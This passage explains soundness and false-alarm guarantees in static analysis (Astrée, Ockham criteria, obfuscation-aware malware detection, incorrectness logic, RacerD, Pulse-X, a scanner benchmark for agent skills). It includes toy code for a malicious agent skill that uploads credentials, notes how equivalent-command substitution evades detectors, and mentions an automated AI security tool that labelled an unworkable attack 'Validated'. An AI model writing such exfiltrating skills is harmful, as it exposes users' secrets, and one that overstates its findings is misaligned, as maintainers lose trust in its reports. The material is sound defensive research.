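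Astrée raised no alarm on the A340 program, so by the soundness theorem no run of that program has a run-time error. The proof depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. Cousot and colleagues define the behaviour of C code by the 1999 C standard and by the particular compiler and machine, which determine details such as the size of integers and the rounding of fractions. They assume that inputs are valid numbers, and they take the physical ranges of sensors from a configuration file that the analysis treats as correct. The file can also set a maximum operating time for the system. In one of their examples, rounding errors make a value grow very slowly, and Astrée bounds it at about 30.7, but only for runs of up to 3.6 million clock ticks, or ten hours if a tick lasts 10 milliseconds.

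The property Astrée proves is also narrow. Astrée would pass a controller that moved the rudder the wrong way, as long as the code had no runtime errors such as overflow or division by zero and nobody had added an assertion about the rudder.

The theorem covers the rules as written on paper, and Astrée is a program meant to implement them. *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009) reports that Astrée then consisted of 80,000 lines of OCaml and 12,000 lines of C. A mistake in that code could make it miss an error, and outsiders can test for such mistakes.

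### NIST's Ockham criteria

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs such a test as part of its Static Analysis Tool Exposition. The rules of the sixth exposition, as set out by Black, in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, are short:

1. The toolmaker must claim soundness.
2. The tool must give a finding on three quarters or more of the sites, which are the places in the code where an error of the relevant kind could occur.
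3. A single wrong finding rules the tool out.

NIST says a sound analyser is valuable because all its findings can be assumed correct. That resembles the bug finder's meaning of "sound", but passing a correct piece of code without an alarm also counts as a finding here, according to a press release for Astrée on PresseBox. A tool that passes a faulty site has made an incorrect finding, so the test catches missed defects too. It follows, according to the release, that a tool must find all defects and have a low rate of false alarms. Meeting the criteria therefore doesn't show that a tool raises no false alarms.

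Frama-C, a French analyser for C, was the only participant in the fifth exposition. NIST reviewed eight classes of its warnings on the Juliet test suite, a collection of C programs with known errors, and concluded that Frama-C satisfied the criteria. The sixth exposition used a newer version of Juliet. Frama-C's *SATE VI Workshop* (2019) counted at least four tools in the track, with details of some results still under discussion, but NIST's final report covers only Astrée and Frama-C with its Eva plug-in. Both satisfied the criteria. According to the Astrée press release, Astrée's tests contained 18,954 faulty sites, and it reported all of them.

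The tools' output revealed many more mistakes in the test material. In the fifth exposition, Frama-C's reports led NIST to three systematic flaws that affected 416 test cases. In the sixth, NIST found several systematic mistakes in Juliet and thousands of mistakes in its list of known errors. An evaluator who had trusted that list would have disqualified tools for correct reports. The toolmakers also had some room to prepare. Frama-C (2018) describes the patches its team applied to the test suites and the settings it chose for Eva, and the team published the material so that others could reproduce the results.

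A test of this kind can refute a claim of soundness but can't prove one. It also gives little evidence of how many false alarms a tool will raise on other code.

### A false alarm for every sound analyser

No sound analyser that always finishes can avoid false alarms on all programs. The halting argument given earlier for uploads already implies this, but a more direct argument produces the offending program. Take any such analyser and write a program P that does the following:

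1. It runs the analyser on P's own text. (A program can contain a description of itself, by a standard technique.)
2. If the analyser raises an alarm, P stops normally.
3. If the analyser raises no alarm, P divides by zero.

If the analyser raises no alarm on P, then P divides by zero and the analyser has missed an error. A sound analyser never misses an error, so it must raise an alarm on P. P then stops normally, which makes the alarm false. The developer could modify the analyser to recognise P and stay silent, but the same method would produce a new program on which the modified analyser, if still sound, raises a false alarm.

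The argument applies only to languages in which one can write an analyser. Some restricted programs have finitely many states, so a checker could in principle try them all, but large programs have too many states for this to be practical. In their 2009 paper, Cousot and colleagues print a small C program on which Astrée raises a false alarm and note that infinitely many other such programs exist.

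They add that for any single program and specification, some finite abstraction is precise enough for the proof. This abstraction is hard to find in practice, but there is a theory of how to find it systematically.

### Refining a domain until it is complete

In *Making Abstract Interpretations Complete*, Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari (2000) ask which summaries a domain lacks when it is not complete for some function f. For example, the interval domain is not complete for absolute value. If x is either −5 or 5, then |x| is always 5. The smallest interval containing both values of x is [−5, 5], which also contains 0, so interval analysis puts |x| in [0, 5]. If the program then divides by |x|, the analyser raises a false alarm.

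For each summary a, let γ(a) be the set of values it covers, and let g(a) be the set of all values that f maps into γ(a). If f is absolute value and a is the interval [5, 5], then g(a) is {−5, 5}, which no interval describes exactly. The construction adds all such sets to the domain, along with their intersections. These new summaries may require others, so the construction repeats until there is nothing left to add. The result, called the complete shell, is the coarsest refinement of the domain that is complete for f.

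To see why these sets are enough, let S be any set of values and let a = α(f(S)), the exact summary of the results. Then f sends S into γ(a), so S lies inside g(a). Since g(a) is now one of the summaries, α(S) covers nothing outside it. So f also sends everything that α(S) covers into γ(a), and the best rule for f returns a or something smaller. Soundness rules out anything smaller, so the rule returns a.

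For intervals and absolute value, one round is enough. The shell adds intervals with a symmetric gap around zero, such as the numbers from −9 to −2 together with those from 2 to 7. With these, the analyser computes that |x| is 5 and no longer raises the false alarm about the division.

The Astrée team knew this theory and chose not to use it. Cousot and colleagues object that completing a domain means computing with infinite sets of program states, in a process that generally never ends. Even if it did end, it would produce only sets, with no compact way to store them and no algorithms for the new rules. In their 2005 paper, they use the filter to criticise a related method, which refines a domain automatically from failed proof attempts. From a finite list of failures with intervals or octagons, that method would have to find the ellipse and produce the algorithms for it, which people did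 for Astrée.

### Completeness on given inputs

A complete shell must be exact for every set of inputs, including sets that never occur in the program. Bruni, Giacobazzi, Gori and Ranzato (2021), in *A Logic for Locally Complete Abstract Interpretations*, ask for less. They call a domain locally complete for f on one set S if

α(f(S)) = α(f(γ(α(S)))).

The left side summarises the real results, and the right side is what the best rule computes from the summary of S. Intervals fail this test for absolute value on {−5, 5}, as the division showed, but pass it on {−5, 0, 5}, because 0 is then a possible result and both sides equal [0, 5].

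The paper's proof rules check this equation step by step along a program. A finished proof yields a set of results that the program can really produce, and this set has the same summary as the set of all the program's results. If the property is one of the domain's summaries, the set contains a violation exactly when the program has one, so the proof either shows that the program satisfies the property or finds a real violation. The proof can be completed only if the equation holds at the steps that the rules check.

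The same four authors turned to steps where it fails in *Abstract Interpretation Repair* (2022). Their repair adds to the domain only what the given set of inputs requires. In the example above, that is the single summary {−5, 5} instead of every interval with a gap. The paper also shows that a coarsest repair of this kind does not always exist, and gives conditions under which it does. The method resembles what the Astrée team did by hand, since both start from a particular imprecise computation and leave the rest of the domain unchanged.

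### What made the case favourable

Hand refinement worked for Astrée partly because the programs are so alike. Software generates most of their code from block diagrams drawn by control engineers. Each block is usually a few statements with at most two nested loops, and one large outer loop runs all the blocks at every clock tick. After the team wrote a domain for one digital filter, they could reuse it on hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

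The language was also restricted. The programs allocate no memory while they run and use no recursion, and Cousot and colleagues also exclude backward jumps and C libraries. A typical Python agent script breaks several of these restrictions.

The Airbus developers had good reason to want the proof. They supplied the input ranges and were not trying to hide overflows from the analyser. Blanchet and colleagues could not ask for changes in how the code was produced, though, and the code generator stored test results in variables for later use, which made the analysis harder. But the program had a ten-year record, so they knew that an alarm almost certainly came from imprecision in their analyser. Someone who checks a stranger's skill has no such record and must investigate each alarm before dismissing it.

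Even with these advantages, Astrée took four or five researchers about seven years. In 2005 its developers expected that analysing programs with more complex memory, or with parts that run without a common clock, would require completely redesigning how the analyser represents memory and iterates over loops.

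## A malware detector whose soundness means no false positives

Astrée's developers could take their definition of an error from the C standard, but no standard defines malice. Dalla Preda and colleagues (programming-languages conference paper, 2007; longer journal version, 2008) start instead from a specimen, a piece of malware already identified. Their detector decides whether a program P contains a specimen M or a disguised copy of it.

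Malware authors disguise copies by obfuscation, which makes a program's text harder to understand without changing what the program does. If O is such a transformation, O(M) is the disguised copy of M. In this paper, a "sound" detector has no false positives and a "complete" one has no misses, which reverses the terms' usual meanings in program verification.

Both guarantees are relative to a stated class of obfuscations because, as Dalla Preda and colleagues point out, someone can always design an obfuscation that defeats a given detector. For a given class, the two guarantees are:

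- **No misses:** for every O in the class, if P contains O(M), the detector flags P.
- **No false positives:** if the detector flags P, then P contains O(M) for some O in the class.

The class of transformations always includes the one that changes nothing, so the specimen counts as a variant of itself. Enlarging the class makes it harder to guarantee no false negatives, because the detector has more variants to catch, but easier to guarantee no false positives, because more programs count as infected. A claim of "no false positives" against a very large class may therefore be weak.

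### Infection as a match between traces

The analysis of the notes script collected the states a program can reach and ignored their order. Here the order matters, because reading a file and then sending a message is different from sending the message first. Dalla Preda and colleagues therefore describe a program by its traces. A trace is a sequence of states, each consisting of the next command and a context, which holds the current values of the variables and memory.

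Three operations then hide whatever should not affect the verdict:

1. Select some of P's commands and keep only the steps at which they run, because malware often sits inside a larger program.
2. Drop the commands and keep only the contexts, so that two commands with the same effect look the same.
3. Apply an abstraction α, which the detector's designer chooses to hide the changes that obfuscation makes.

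P counts as infected if, for some selection of its commands,

α(contexts of M) ⊆ α(contexts of the selected part of P).

Every trace of the specimen, for every possible input, needs a match in P.

### A specimen with three steps

Suppose the specimen comes from a fake weather tool that steals the agent's configuration file:

```
1  a = config
2  b = encode(a)
3  outbox = b
```

Here config and outbox are fixed places on the machine. The first holds the configuration file, and the system sends whatever is in the second over the network. A second skill contains this copy:

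```
1  x = config
2  x = x + ""
3  y = encode(x)
4  y = y + ""
5  outbox = y
```

The copy has new variable names, and its lines 2 and 4 have no effect, because they only add an empty string. Let c be the contents of the file and e the encoded version. The contexts after each step are as follows, with config = c in all of them:

| Specimen | Copy |
|---|---|
| a = c | x = c |
| | x = c |
| a = c, b = e | x = c, y = e |
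| | x = c, y = e |
| a = c, b = e, outbox = e | x = c, y = e, outbox = e |

A text search for the specimen's lines would not find any of them in the copy. Now let α do two things. It renames the variables v1, v2 and so on, in the order in which they first receive a value, and it deletes any context that is identical to the one before. Both programs then give the same list for every c:

(v1 = c), (v1 = c, v2 = e), (v1 = c, v2 = e, outbox = e).

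The test succeeds, and the detector flags the copy.

If α gives every program the same summary as its obfuscated version, the detector does not miss any program P that contains O(M). Selecting exactly the commands of O(M) from P gives the summary of O(M), which equals that of M, so the test succeeds.

Ruling out false positives requires showing the converse, that any lines of P that pass the test are a variant of the specimen. For every c, such lines make the same changes as the specimen in the same order, apart from variable names and steps without effect. They may use different commands, because the second operation discarded the commands. For example, P might compute e with its own routine. If the class also allows replacing a command with an equivalent one, the selected lines are a variant of the specimen and the alarm is true. If the class allows only renaming and inserted steps, the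 alarm in this example is a false positive, even though P steals the file just as the specimen does.

### The same specimen with a coarser abstraction

A real weather tool might contain these lines:

```
1  city = location
2  q = encode(city)
3  outbox = q
```

The user has typed a town into the location setting, and the tool sends it to a forecasting service. The detector above raises no alarm, because no context of these lines includes config.

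If we replace α with a coarser abstraction that discards all values and their origins, the summary records only that a first variable received a value, then a second variable, then the outbox. The specimen and its copy still have the same summary, so the detector still catches the copy. But the weather tool has that summary too, so the detector also flags it. This is a false positive, because renaming variables, inserting idle steps or swapping equivalent commands can't turn the theft of a configuration file into a weather request.

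An abstraction that discarded everything would give every program the same summary. Obfuscation could never change that summary, so the detector would miss no infected program, but it would also flag every program as infected with every specimen. Dalla Preda and colleagues use this example to show that their condition for avoiding misses does not prevent false positives, and they report that they have no comparable condition on α that does.

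A further theorem works backwards from α to the class of transformations. Under this theorem, the detector has no false positives if, whenever the abstract traces match, some transformation in the class explains the match. To meet that condition with the coarse abstraction above, the class would need to include a transformation that turns the thief into the weather tool. The theorem would then hold, but it wouldn't be worth relying on, because flagging the weather tool would count as a correct detection.

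### A guarantee against both errors

The framework's main positive result concerns conservative obfuscations. These keep every trace of the original, in order, inside some trace of the new program, possibly with other contexts in between. Four common disguises are conservative:

- writing the commands in a different order and adding jumps that restore the order of execution
- adding tests whose outcome the obfuscator knows but an analyst can't easily work out
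- adding commands that have no effect
- replacing commands with equivalent ones

Any combination of them is conservative too. For this class, α keeps only the parts of P's traces that are also traces of the specimen. Dalla Preda and colleagues prove that the resulting detector has neither misses nor false positives.

The proof that there are no false positives starts from a successful match, which means that every trace of the specimen occurs, in order, inside some trace of the selected commands. In the proof, this alone makes the selected commands a conservative variant of the specimen. So if the contexts of a harmless backup skill contain those of the three-step specimen, the alarm counts as a true positive under the theorem. The theorem is about whether the specimen's behaviour is present. Whoever chose the specimen decided that this behaviour was malicious, and the proof applies that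 decision to every program with the same behaviour.

Renaming variables isn't conservative, since the old names disappear from the contexts. For renaming alone, the paper proves both guarantees with the numbering of variables used above. Combining abstractions is harder. The guarantee against misses carries over to a combination if the two abstractions give the same result in either order. For the guarantee against false positives, the theorem needs a much stronger condition on the abstraction α₁ that handles the last obfuscation applied:

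α₁(X) ⊆ α₁(Y) implies X ⊆ Y.

An abstraction with this property never gives two different sets the same summary. Numbering the variables lacks this property because it is meant to give a program and its renamed copy the same summary. Ruling out false positives for a combination that ends with renaming therefore requires a separate argument, like the one for the three-step specimen.

Requiring a match for every trace can also be too strict. A virus may do nothing harmful until a certain date, and a program that contains only its attack wouldn't match the virus's harmless traces. The framework therefore lets an expert name the malicious traces, states or actions, and compares only those. Comparing only certain states also catches copies that swap two independent steps, a change that is not conservative. But each relaxation makes more programs count as infected, so a detector can again meet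 the guarantee against false positives more easily without being any better.

### Signature matching

Antivirus scanners have traditionally looked for a signature, a sequence of consecutive commands taken from the malware specimen. In the journal version, Dalla Preda and colleagues prove that signature matching is generally sound but not complete. By their definitions, this means it raises no false positives but misses some variants.

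The first half assumes that ideal signatures are always available. A signature is ideal if it occurs in P exactly when P is infected with M. The proof then follows directly from the definition. If the scanner finds the signature in P, P is infected, so no alarm can be false, whatever obfuscation anyone uses.

Dalla Preda and colleagues take this to confirm that signature matching has a low false positive rate, and they blame any false positives on how people extract signatures. The theorem supports the second point better than the first, since it contains no information about real signatures. Suppose an analyst takes only the last two lines of the three-step specimen as its signature. Any harmless program that encodes a variable a into b and puts b in the outbox then triggers an alarm. The theorem assumes that the analyst has already chosen a signature that no harmless program matches.

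Ideal signatures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of infection, which compares contexts and ignores commands. If someone replaces the signature's commands with equivalent ones, the program stays infected but no longer contains the signature. The proof against false positives still holds, because it needs only that every program containing the signature is infected.

Signature matching catches every copy made by a given obfuscation if and only if that obfuscation leaves signatures intact. Reordering commands doesn't leave them intact, because it puts jumps between the signature's commands. A scanner can catch reordered copies by allowing arbitrary commands between those of the signature, but it still misses copies that replace the signature's commands with equivalent ones.

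### The semantics-aware detector and its oracles

*Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) proposed a detector that compares a program with a template of malicious behaviour. The detector first looks for commands that match those in the template, allowing for different variable names. It then checks that values are unchanged from one matched command to the next. In the three-step example, the value read from config must be unchanged when the program encodes it.

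The detector relies on two helper procedures. One turns the program's binary file into a graph showing the order in which its commands can run. The other determines whether a stretch of code leaves a value unchanged. Dalla Preda and colleagues call such helpers oracles and assume they are perfect and return results immediately.

They first define a detector that works on traces and prove that, with perfect oracles, it gives the same verdict as the real detector on every program. Then they compare the effects of each obfuscation with what the trace detector ignores. They apply the same method to signature matching and to a detector by Kinder, Katzenbeisser, Schallhart and Veith, which checks whether a program satisfies a logical formula describing the malware. The table gives the results for misses, assuming perfect oracles.

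| Obfuscation | Signature matching catches every copy | Semantics-aware detector catches every copy | Formula-based detector catches every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering with jumps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Commands without effect | No | Yes | No |
| Renamed variables | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalent commands | No | No | No |

The abstract of *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* calls the detector resilient to common obfuscations, but the last row shows a limit to that claim. To evade detection, an attacker only has to replace one of the malware's commands on every path, such as the first, with an equivalent that the template doesn't recognise.

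Dalla Preda and colleagues credit the 2005 paper with proving that the semantics-aware detector has no false positives, again relative to perfect oracles. They prove the same for the formula-based detector, assuming a perfect oracle supplies the formula. As with ideal signatures, the result depends mostly on that assumption.

Real helpers are imperfect, since even converting a binary file back into commands can be difficult, and by Rice's theorem no program can always tell whether a piece of code leaves a value unchanged. Suppose a skill reads the configuration file into x and then runs x = clean(x) before encoding x. If clean replaces the secret with an empty string, the upload is harmless, and a helper that wrongly reports "unchanged" causes a false positive. If clean leaves x alone, a helper that wrongly reports "changed" causes the detector to miss a harmful upload.

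The journal version shows that when the oracles can fail, the real detector still lacks every guarantee the ideal one lacks, but may not have the guarantees the ideal one has. So the "No" entries in the table also apply to working software, while the "Yes" entries and the promise of no false positives are guaranteed only for the ideal version.

### Known specimens and exact traces

The framework covers only what the paper calls "variants of existing malware", so someone must already have found a specimen and formally described its behaviour. With the fake weather tool on ClawHub as the specimen, the detector could find disguised copies of that tool. It would not flag the prediction-market skills with a backdoor, which behave differently and so are not variants of the weather tool. Missing them would not contradict any theorem in the paper.

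Dalla Preda's doctoral thesis, *Code Obfuscation and Malware Detection by Abstract Interpretation*, contrasts signature matching with anomaly detection, which flags any departure from normal behaviour. Anomaly detection can catch previously unseen malware, but it usually produces many false alarms because harmless systems often behave unusually too.

The trace detector can rule out both errors for a known specimen without contradicting Rice's theorem because it is not an algorithm. It needs the exact set of P's traces, and no program can compute that set for every P. Dalla Preda and colleagues acknowledge this and leave to future work the search for approximations that "minimize false positives while preserving completeness". Such a tool would still guarantee no misses but would only aim to avoid false positives.

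P's traces are on the right of the ⊆ sign in the infection test, so approximating them puts one of the guarantees at risk. An over-approximation adds traces that never happen, so a match may depend on an impossible run. For example, the first analysis of the notes script allowed for an upload on line 4, which never runs. A detector using that analysis could match the script with a specimen that reads a file and uploads it. An under-approximation contains only real traces, so every match is real, but it may leave out a trace that contains the specimen.

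## RacerD and incorrectness logic: proving that every alarm is real

An under-approximation contains only real behaviour, so every alarm based on it is true. Peter O'Hearn turned this principle into a system of proof rules in *Incorrectness Logic* (2020). Shortly before, he and two colleagues had proved a theorem ruling out false alarms in a version of RacerD, a bug finder that Facebook ran on its own code.

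### Two triples for the notes script

A triple describes a program C by a set p of starting states and a set q of results. Let end(p) be the set of all states in which C can finish after starting in p. *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) sets two kinds of triple side by side, and they differ only in the direction of an inclusion:

- The Hoare triple {p} C {q} means end(p) ⊆ q. Every result of running C from p lies in q.
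- The incorrectness triple [p] C [q] means q ⊆ end(p). Some run of C from p reaches each state in q.

For the notes script, let p contain only the starting state. The refined analysis proved the Hoare triple with q = "the log has no network entry". The triple with q = "the log stays within (READ, WRITE)" is also valid, although no run writes to the network, because q may include states that never occur. The first analysis proved only this weaker triple, so its alarm could be false.

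The incorrectness triple with q = "the log contains a network WRITE" is invalid because no run of the script reaches such a state. An analyser that must prove an incorrectness triple before raising an alarm therefore raises none here.

Now suppose that line 1 reads mode from a settings file that may contain "sync". Let q contain a single state, in which mode is "sync", text is "buy milk", n is 1, and the log lists two file reads and a network write. This incorrectness triple is valid because a run with that setting and that one-line note ends in this state. The state breaks the skill's declaration, so the triple proves a violation. In general, if q is not empty and every state in it is a violation, then q ⊆ end(p) guarantees that some run commits a violation, which is the bug finder's guarantee, A ⇒ V.

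The description of q has to be exact. For the original script, q = "n is 1" would make the triple invalid, because it also covers states where mode is "sync". *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* (2025) relaxes this requirement so that q only has to constrain the relevant variables.

Unlike a valid Hoare triple, which stays valid if the postcondition q grows, a valid incorrectness triple stays valid if q shrinks. A bug finder may therefore follow one path and ignore the others, or run a loop three times and stop, so it needs no widening. O'Hearn proved that his rules can derive a triple if and only if it is valid, a result that *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) restates. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the existence of a proof puts no limit on how long a program may have to search for it.

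But q can also be empty. The triple [p] C [∅] is valid for every program, including one that uploads the user's entire disk. If a bug finder of this kind raises no alarm, it may have proved only this triple.

De Vries and Koutavas reversed the inclusion before O'Hearn did, according to *Incorrectness Logic for Graph Programs* (2021). Their Reverse Hoare Logic dealt with programs that finish normally, and O'Hearn extended it to executions that end in errors. The extension matters for security because a script might upload a file and then loop forever, leaving no final state for q. If an undeclared upload counts as an error that stops the run, q can include the state at that point.

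### A theorem for an idealised RacerD

RacerD looks for data races in Java programs. A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and no common lock prevents simultaneous access. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) reports that Facebook's developers had fixed over 2,500 races that RacerD found.

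RacerD can miss races, so the usual soundness theorem does not apply to it. Its developers twice tried standard techniques to reduce the misses, but both changes caused too many extra false alarms to go into production. RacerD still seemed too accurate for its success to be luck, so Gorogiannis and colleagues looked for a different theorem and proved one for a modified analyser, RacerDX.

Three methods from their paper, slightly simplified, show how it works:

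```
meps(b):  with lock: print(b.f)
reps(b):  b.f = 42
beps(b):  b = new Bloop();  b.f = 239
```

If two threads call meps and reps with the same object, they race on b.f, since reps doesn't take the lock. But meps and beps don't race, because beps first replaces b with a new object that the other thread cannot see.

For each method, RacerDX records every access to a path such as b.f, and whether the method holds the lock at that point. It also records which variables and paths the method reads or assigns along the way. It reports a race between two methods if four conditions hold:

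1. Both access the same sequence of fields.
2. At least one of them writes.
3. At most one of them holds the lock.
4. Neither reads or assigns a shorter part of the path, such as b in b.f.

The fourth condition removes the false race between meps and beps, because beps assigns b.

The theorem concerns an idealised language with these restrictions:

- There is one class of objects, whose fields only point to other objects, and the program never frees an object.
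- Two threads share a single lock, and each block that takes it also releases it.
- There are no global variables, and local variables get a value before use.
- Methods return no value and never call themselves, directly or indirectly.
- Every test and every loop condition can go either way.

For programs in this language, Gorogiannis and colleagues prove that every race RacerDX reports can occur from some starting state under some interleaving of the two threads. The first half of the proof is a completeness theorem, of the kind introduced for the notes script, that the computed summary of a method equals the abstraction of all its executions. Every access recorded in the summary therefore happens in some run.

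The second half builds the race. For meps and reps, both threads start with the same object, and reps pauses when it is about to write b.f. It holds no lock, so meps can take the lock and run until it is about to read b.f. Neither method has changed b, so both are about to access the same location.

### Why a report on real Java can still be false

The theorem depends mostly on its assumption about tests. Suppose one method writes x.f only when a debugging flag is on, another reads x.f only when it is off, and the flag never changes. No execution of the Java program has a race on x.f. In the idealised language both tests can succeed, so the race is real there, and RacerDX reports it without contradicting the theorem.

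The same thing would happen with the notes script. If the test on line 3 could go either way, some run would upload the file, and an upload detector with a true positives theorem could flag line 4. The alarm would still be false for the script as written. Gorogiannis and colleagues describe their result as an under-approximation of an over-approximation. They first add executions by letting tests go either way, then prove that every report corresponds to some execution in the enlarged set.

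They argue that the assumption suits most of Facebook's product code, where developers rarely avoid races by choosing a branch. It suits Litho, Facebook's user interface library, less well because some Litho code tests a condition to decide whether it needs a lock, and RacerD can raise false alarms on such code. Endless recursion before an access can also make a report false, since the program never reaches the access.

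The theorem holds for RacerDX but not for RacerD, the tool that Facebook deployed. On five of six open-source projects, RacerDX made between 10% and 57% fewer reports than RacerD; on the sixth, RacerD made only two reports. Gorogiannis and colleagues examined a sample of the reports that only RacerD made, and all of them were real races that RacerDX had missed. They see the theorem mainly as a way to help designers understand an analyser, rather than as a guarantee to programmers.

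### Pulse-X on OpenSSL

RacerD came before incorrectness logic, but Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, designed a new analyser, Pulse-X, around incorrectness triples. Pulse-X looks for two kinds of memory error in C and C++ programs: following a null pointer, which points to no object, and leaking memory, or losing track of it without freeing it.

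Pulse-X analyses one function at a time and summarises it as a set of triples, which it reuses when analysing that function's callers. It unrolls each loop a limited number of times and drops paths beyond a fixed number, both of which can only remove results from q. Le and colleagues call the theorem that justifies these summaries "soundness", in the bug finder's sense that the summaries contain only real results.

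A true triple about one function is not always worth reporting. A function that writes to whatever address its caller supplies will crash if the address is null, but its callers may never supply null. Le and colleagues call such an error latent, and they call an error manifest if it can occur whatever the caller does. They prove that if a function in a complete program has a manifest error, either the program never calls that function or some execution from the program's start ends in an error.

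Researchers tested Pulse-X on OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and compared it with Infer, an industrial analyser that uses heuristics to decide which failed proofs to report. Because the version of OpenSSL was old, they could count how many reports matched bugs that developers had since fixed. Pulse-X found 306 issues and reported 26 of them, of which 19 had been fixed (73%). Infer made 80 reports, of which 39 had been fixed (49%). Only eight fixed bugs appeared in both lists.

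Pulse-X reports memory leaks even when they are latent, because a leak is rarely the caller's fault. The paper's counts imply that all 12 of Pulse-X's null-pointer reports on the old version matched fixes, and that the seven reports without a known fix were all latent leaks. The theorem about manifest errors doesn't cover latent leaks.

On a newer version, OpenSSL 3.0.0, Pulse-X made 30 reports. Le and colleagues judged 15 real, five doubtful and ten probably false. They submitted the 15, and OpenSSL's maintainers accepted and fixed them all. Infer made 116 reports on the same version. The researchers noticed more than 40 that were likely false but did not fully examine the rest, so the comparison between the two tools is incomplete.

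Pulse-X has a true positives theorem, but ten of its 30 reports were false alarms because the theorem covers only programs whose functions are all known. When a function's code is unavailable, Pulse-X assumes that the function returns an arbitrary value and changes little else. In one case this led it to treat a permanent object as a temporary one and report a leak. Le and colleagues could have announced an observed false positive rate of zero on OpenSSL by suppressing reports that involve unknown code. They declined because the filter would also have removed five of the 15 confirmed bugs.

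### What a witness execution settles

An OpenSSL maintainer at first rejected one of the 15 confirmed bugs, saying that the memory allocation function involved stops the program when it fails. But the chain of calls that Pulse-X had printed for the error went through a different function with the same name, which did not stop the program. Once the researchers pointed this out, the maintainer accepted the bug.

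Reports generated with AI make such evidence more important. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) contrasts two of them. The first, from an automated security tool, concerned Browser-use, a library that lets AI agents operate a web browser. It described an attack that would work if an outsider could control a certain web address, and labelled the scenario "Validated". The project rejected the report because the address is a constant in the code, much like `mode` in the notes script. A valid triple would have needed a starting state in which the address had some other value, and no such state exists. The second report, made with Claude, identified an inverted check for missing encryption keys in OpenSSL, and a maintainer confirmed it.

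Recent theory has extended the range of such proofs. Pulse-X relies on incorrectness separation logic, a variant for programs that allocate memory. *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* (Lee and Nakazawa, 2025) proves that a version of this logic can derive every valid triple if its formulas can be infinitely long. *Mizzle* (2026) presents what it tentatively describes as the first under-approximate logic for concurrent programs with a proof of completeness, and applies it to "agentic bug certification". Others can check a proof in such a logic without trusting the person or tool that found the bug.

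### Proved safe, proved violating or unknown

With any such logic, the absence of an alarm does not show that the code is free of bugs. Pulse-X missed a real null-pointer error in OpenSSL's main program because it reached its limit on paths before the faulty call, which came after 20 tests and two loops. *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a keynote talk, reported only three missed races from RacerD's year in production, all caused by implementation bugs. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since developers can report a missed race only if they find it some other way.

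To get useful answers in both directions, one analyser can run both kinds of analysis on the same program and property:

| Over-approximation | Under-approximation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No violation found | Proved safe |
| Alarm | Violation found | Proved violating |
| Alarm | No violation found | Unknown |
| No alarm | Violation found | One of the analyses is wrong |

The last row cannot occur if both theorems hold for the same definition of execution, so checking for it also tests the implementation. With the nine summaries alone, the notes script is "unknown". With constant propagation added, it is "proved safe", and the version that reads a settings file can be "proved violating". By Rice's theorem, some programs will remain "unknown" however much the developers refine either half.

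A single theory can also cover both proving safety and finding real violations. When the rules of Bruni and colleagues for local completeness succeed, they yield either a proof of safety or a real violation. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) presents a general logic that includes incorrectness logic as one instance. It uses that instance to refute the claim that a variable x never equals 2, by deriving a triple whose results include x = 2.

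Others have tried to reduce the number of "unknown" answers with language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, in which a model writes a harness (a small program that sets up the suspect code) and Frama-C's Eva analyses the result. On a test set of 160 known false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs, EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 filtered out 102 of the false alarms and kept all 40 bugs. With three other models it kept 39, 38 and 37 bugs, and left the remaining cases unresolved. These measurements are not a guarantee, because a mistake in a harness could still make Eva miss a real bug. A discarded alarm therefore means "probably safe", which is not one of the three answers.

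### Two skills with the same effects

Suppose two skills contain the same lines of code:

```
1  data = read("credentials")
2  post(host, data)
```

Both skills take host from their settings. The first is a backup the user asked for, and its host is the user's own server, while the second is a theft whose host belongs to the thief. A marketplace has a written policy that "no skill sends the contents of the credentials file over the network".

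An under-approximating analyser can prove that both skills violate this policy. If the file contains some text k, a run of either skill ends with data equal to k and a log containing a file read followed by a network write. This run is a witness to the violation, so the alarm is not a product of the analyser's imprecision.

For less direct code, a log of accesses does not prove a leak, because a skill might read the credentials and then send something unrelated. One can prove a leak by comparing two runs that differ only in the file's contents. If the messages differ, some information about the credentials has leaked. *An Under-Approximate Relational Logic* (2020) gives rules for proving violations that appear only in such comparisons. *Compositional Vulnerability Detection with Insecurity Separation Logic* (2021) describes two related tools, Underflow and Pulse-InsecSL, both of which detected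 the known vulnerabilities in the paper's sample programs.

Malice depends on intent and consent, but the code is the same in both cases, so a checker that examines only the code must give both skills the same verdict. Calling both malicious wrongly accuses the author of the backup, and calling both harmless misses the theft. Unlike Rice's theorem, this argument doesn't depend on the limits of computation, so even a checker with a perfect list of every execution of the code would make one of these mistakes.

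An analyser can distinguish the backup from the theft if the policy allows uploads only to hosts that the user has approved and the analyser also reads the settings. But this relies on information from the user, and the policy still only approximates malice. An honest developer can violate it by mistyping the backup server's address, and a thief can comply with it by renting space from an approved storage company. If the analyser has a true positives theorem whose assumptions hold for a skill, a marketplace can publish the finding that the skill is able to send the credentials file to an unapproved host, but it needs evidence from outside the code to call the author a thief.

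## Zero false positives in 270 skills: what a measured rate shows

No theorem about code alone can guarantee that a scanner will never flag harmless code as malicious, so developers of malware scanners measure how often it happens. Bhardwaj's figure of zero false positives for SkillFortify is one such measurement.

### The 540 generated skills

Bhardwaj's benchmark has 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, all written by a program. A third are Claude Code skills, a third are OpenClaw skills, and a third are configuration files for Model Context Protocol servers. Each malicious skill contains one of 13 types of attack, such as stealing credentials or mining cryptocurrency. The harmless ones do jobs like formatting JSON files or checking disk usage.

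A skill counts as flagged if SkillFortify reports at least one finding of medium severity or higher. By this rule, SkillFortify flagged 250 of the malicious skills and none of the harmless ones, for a recall of 92.6% and a precision of 100%.

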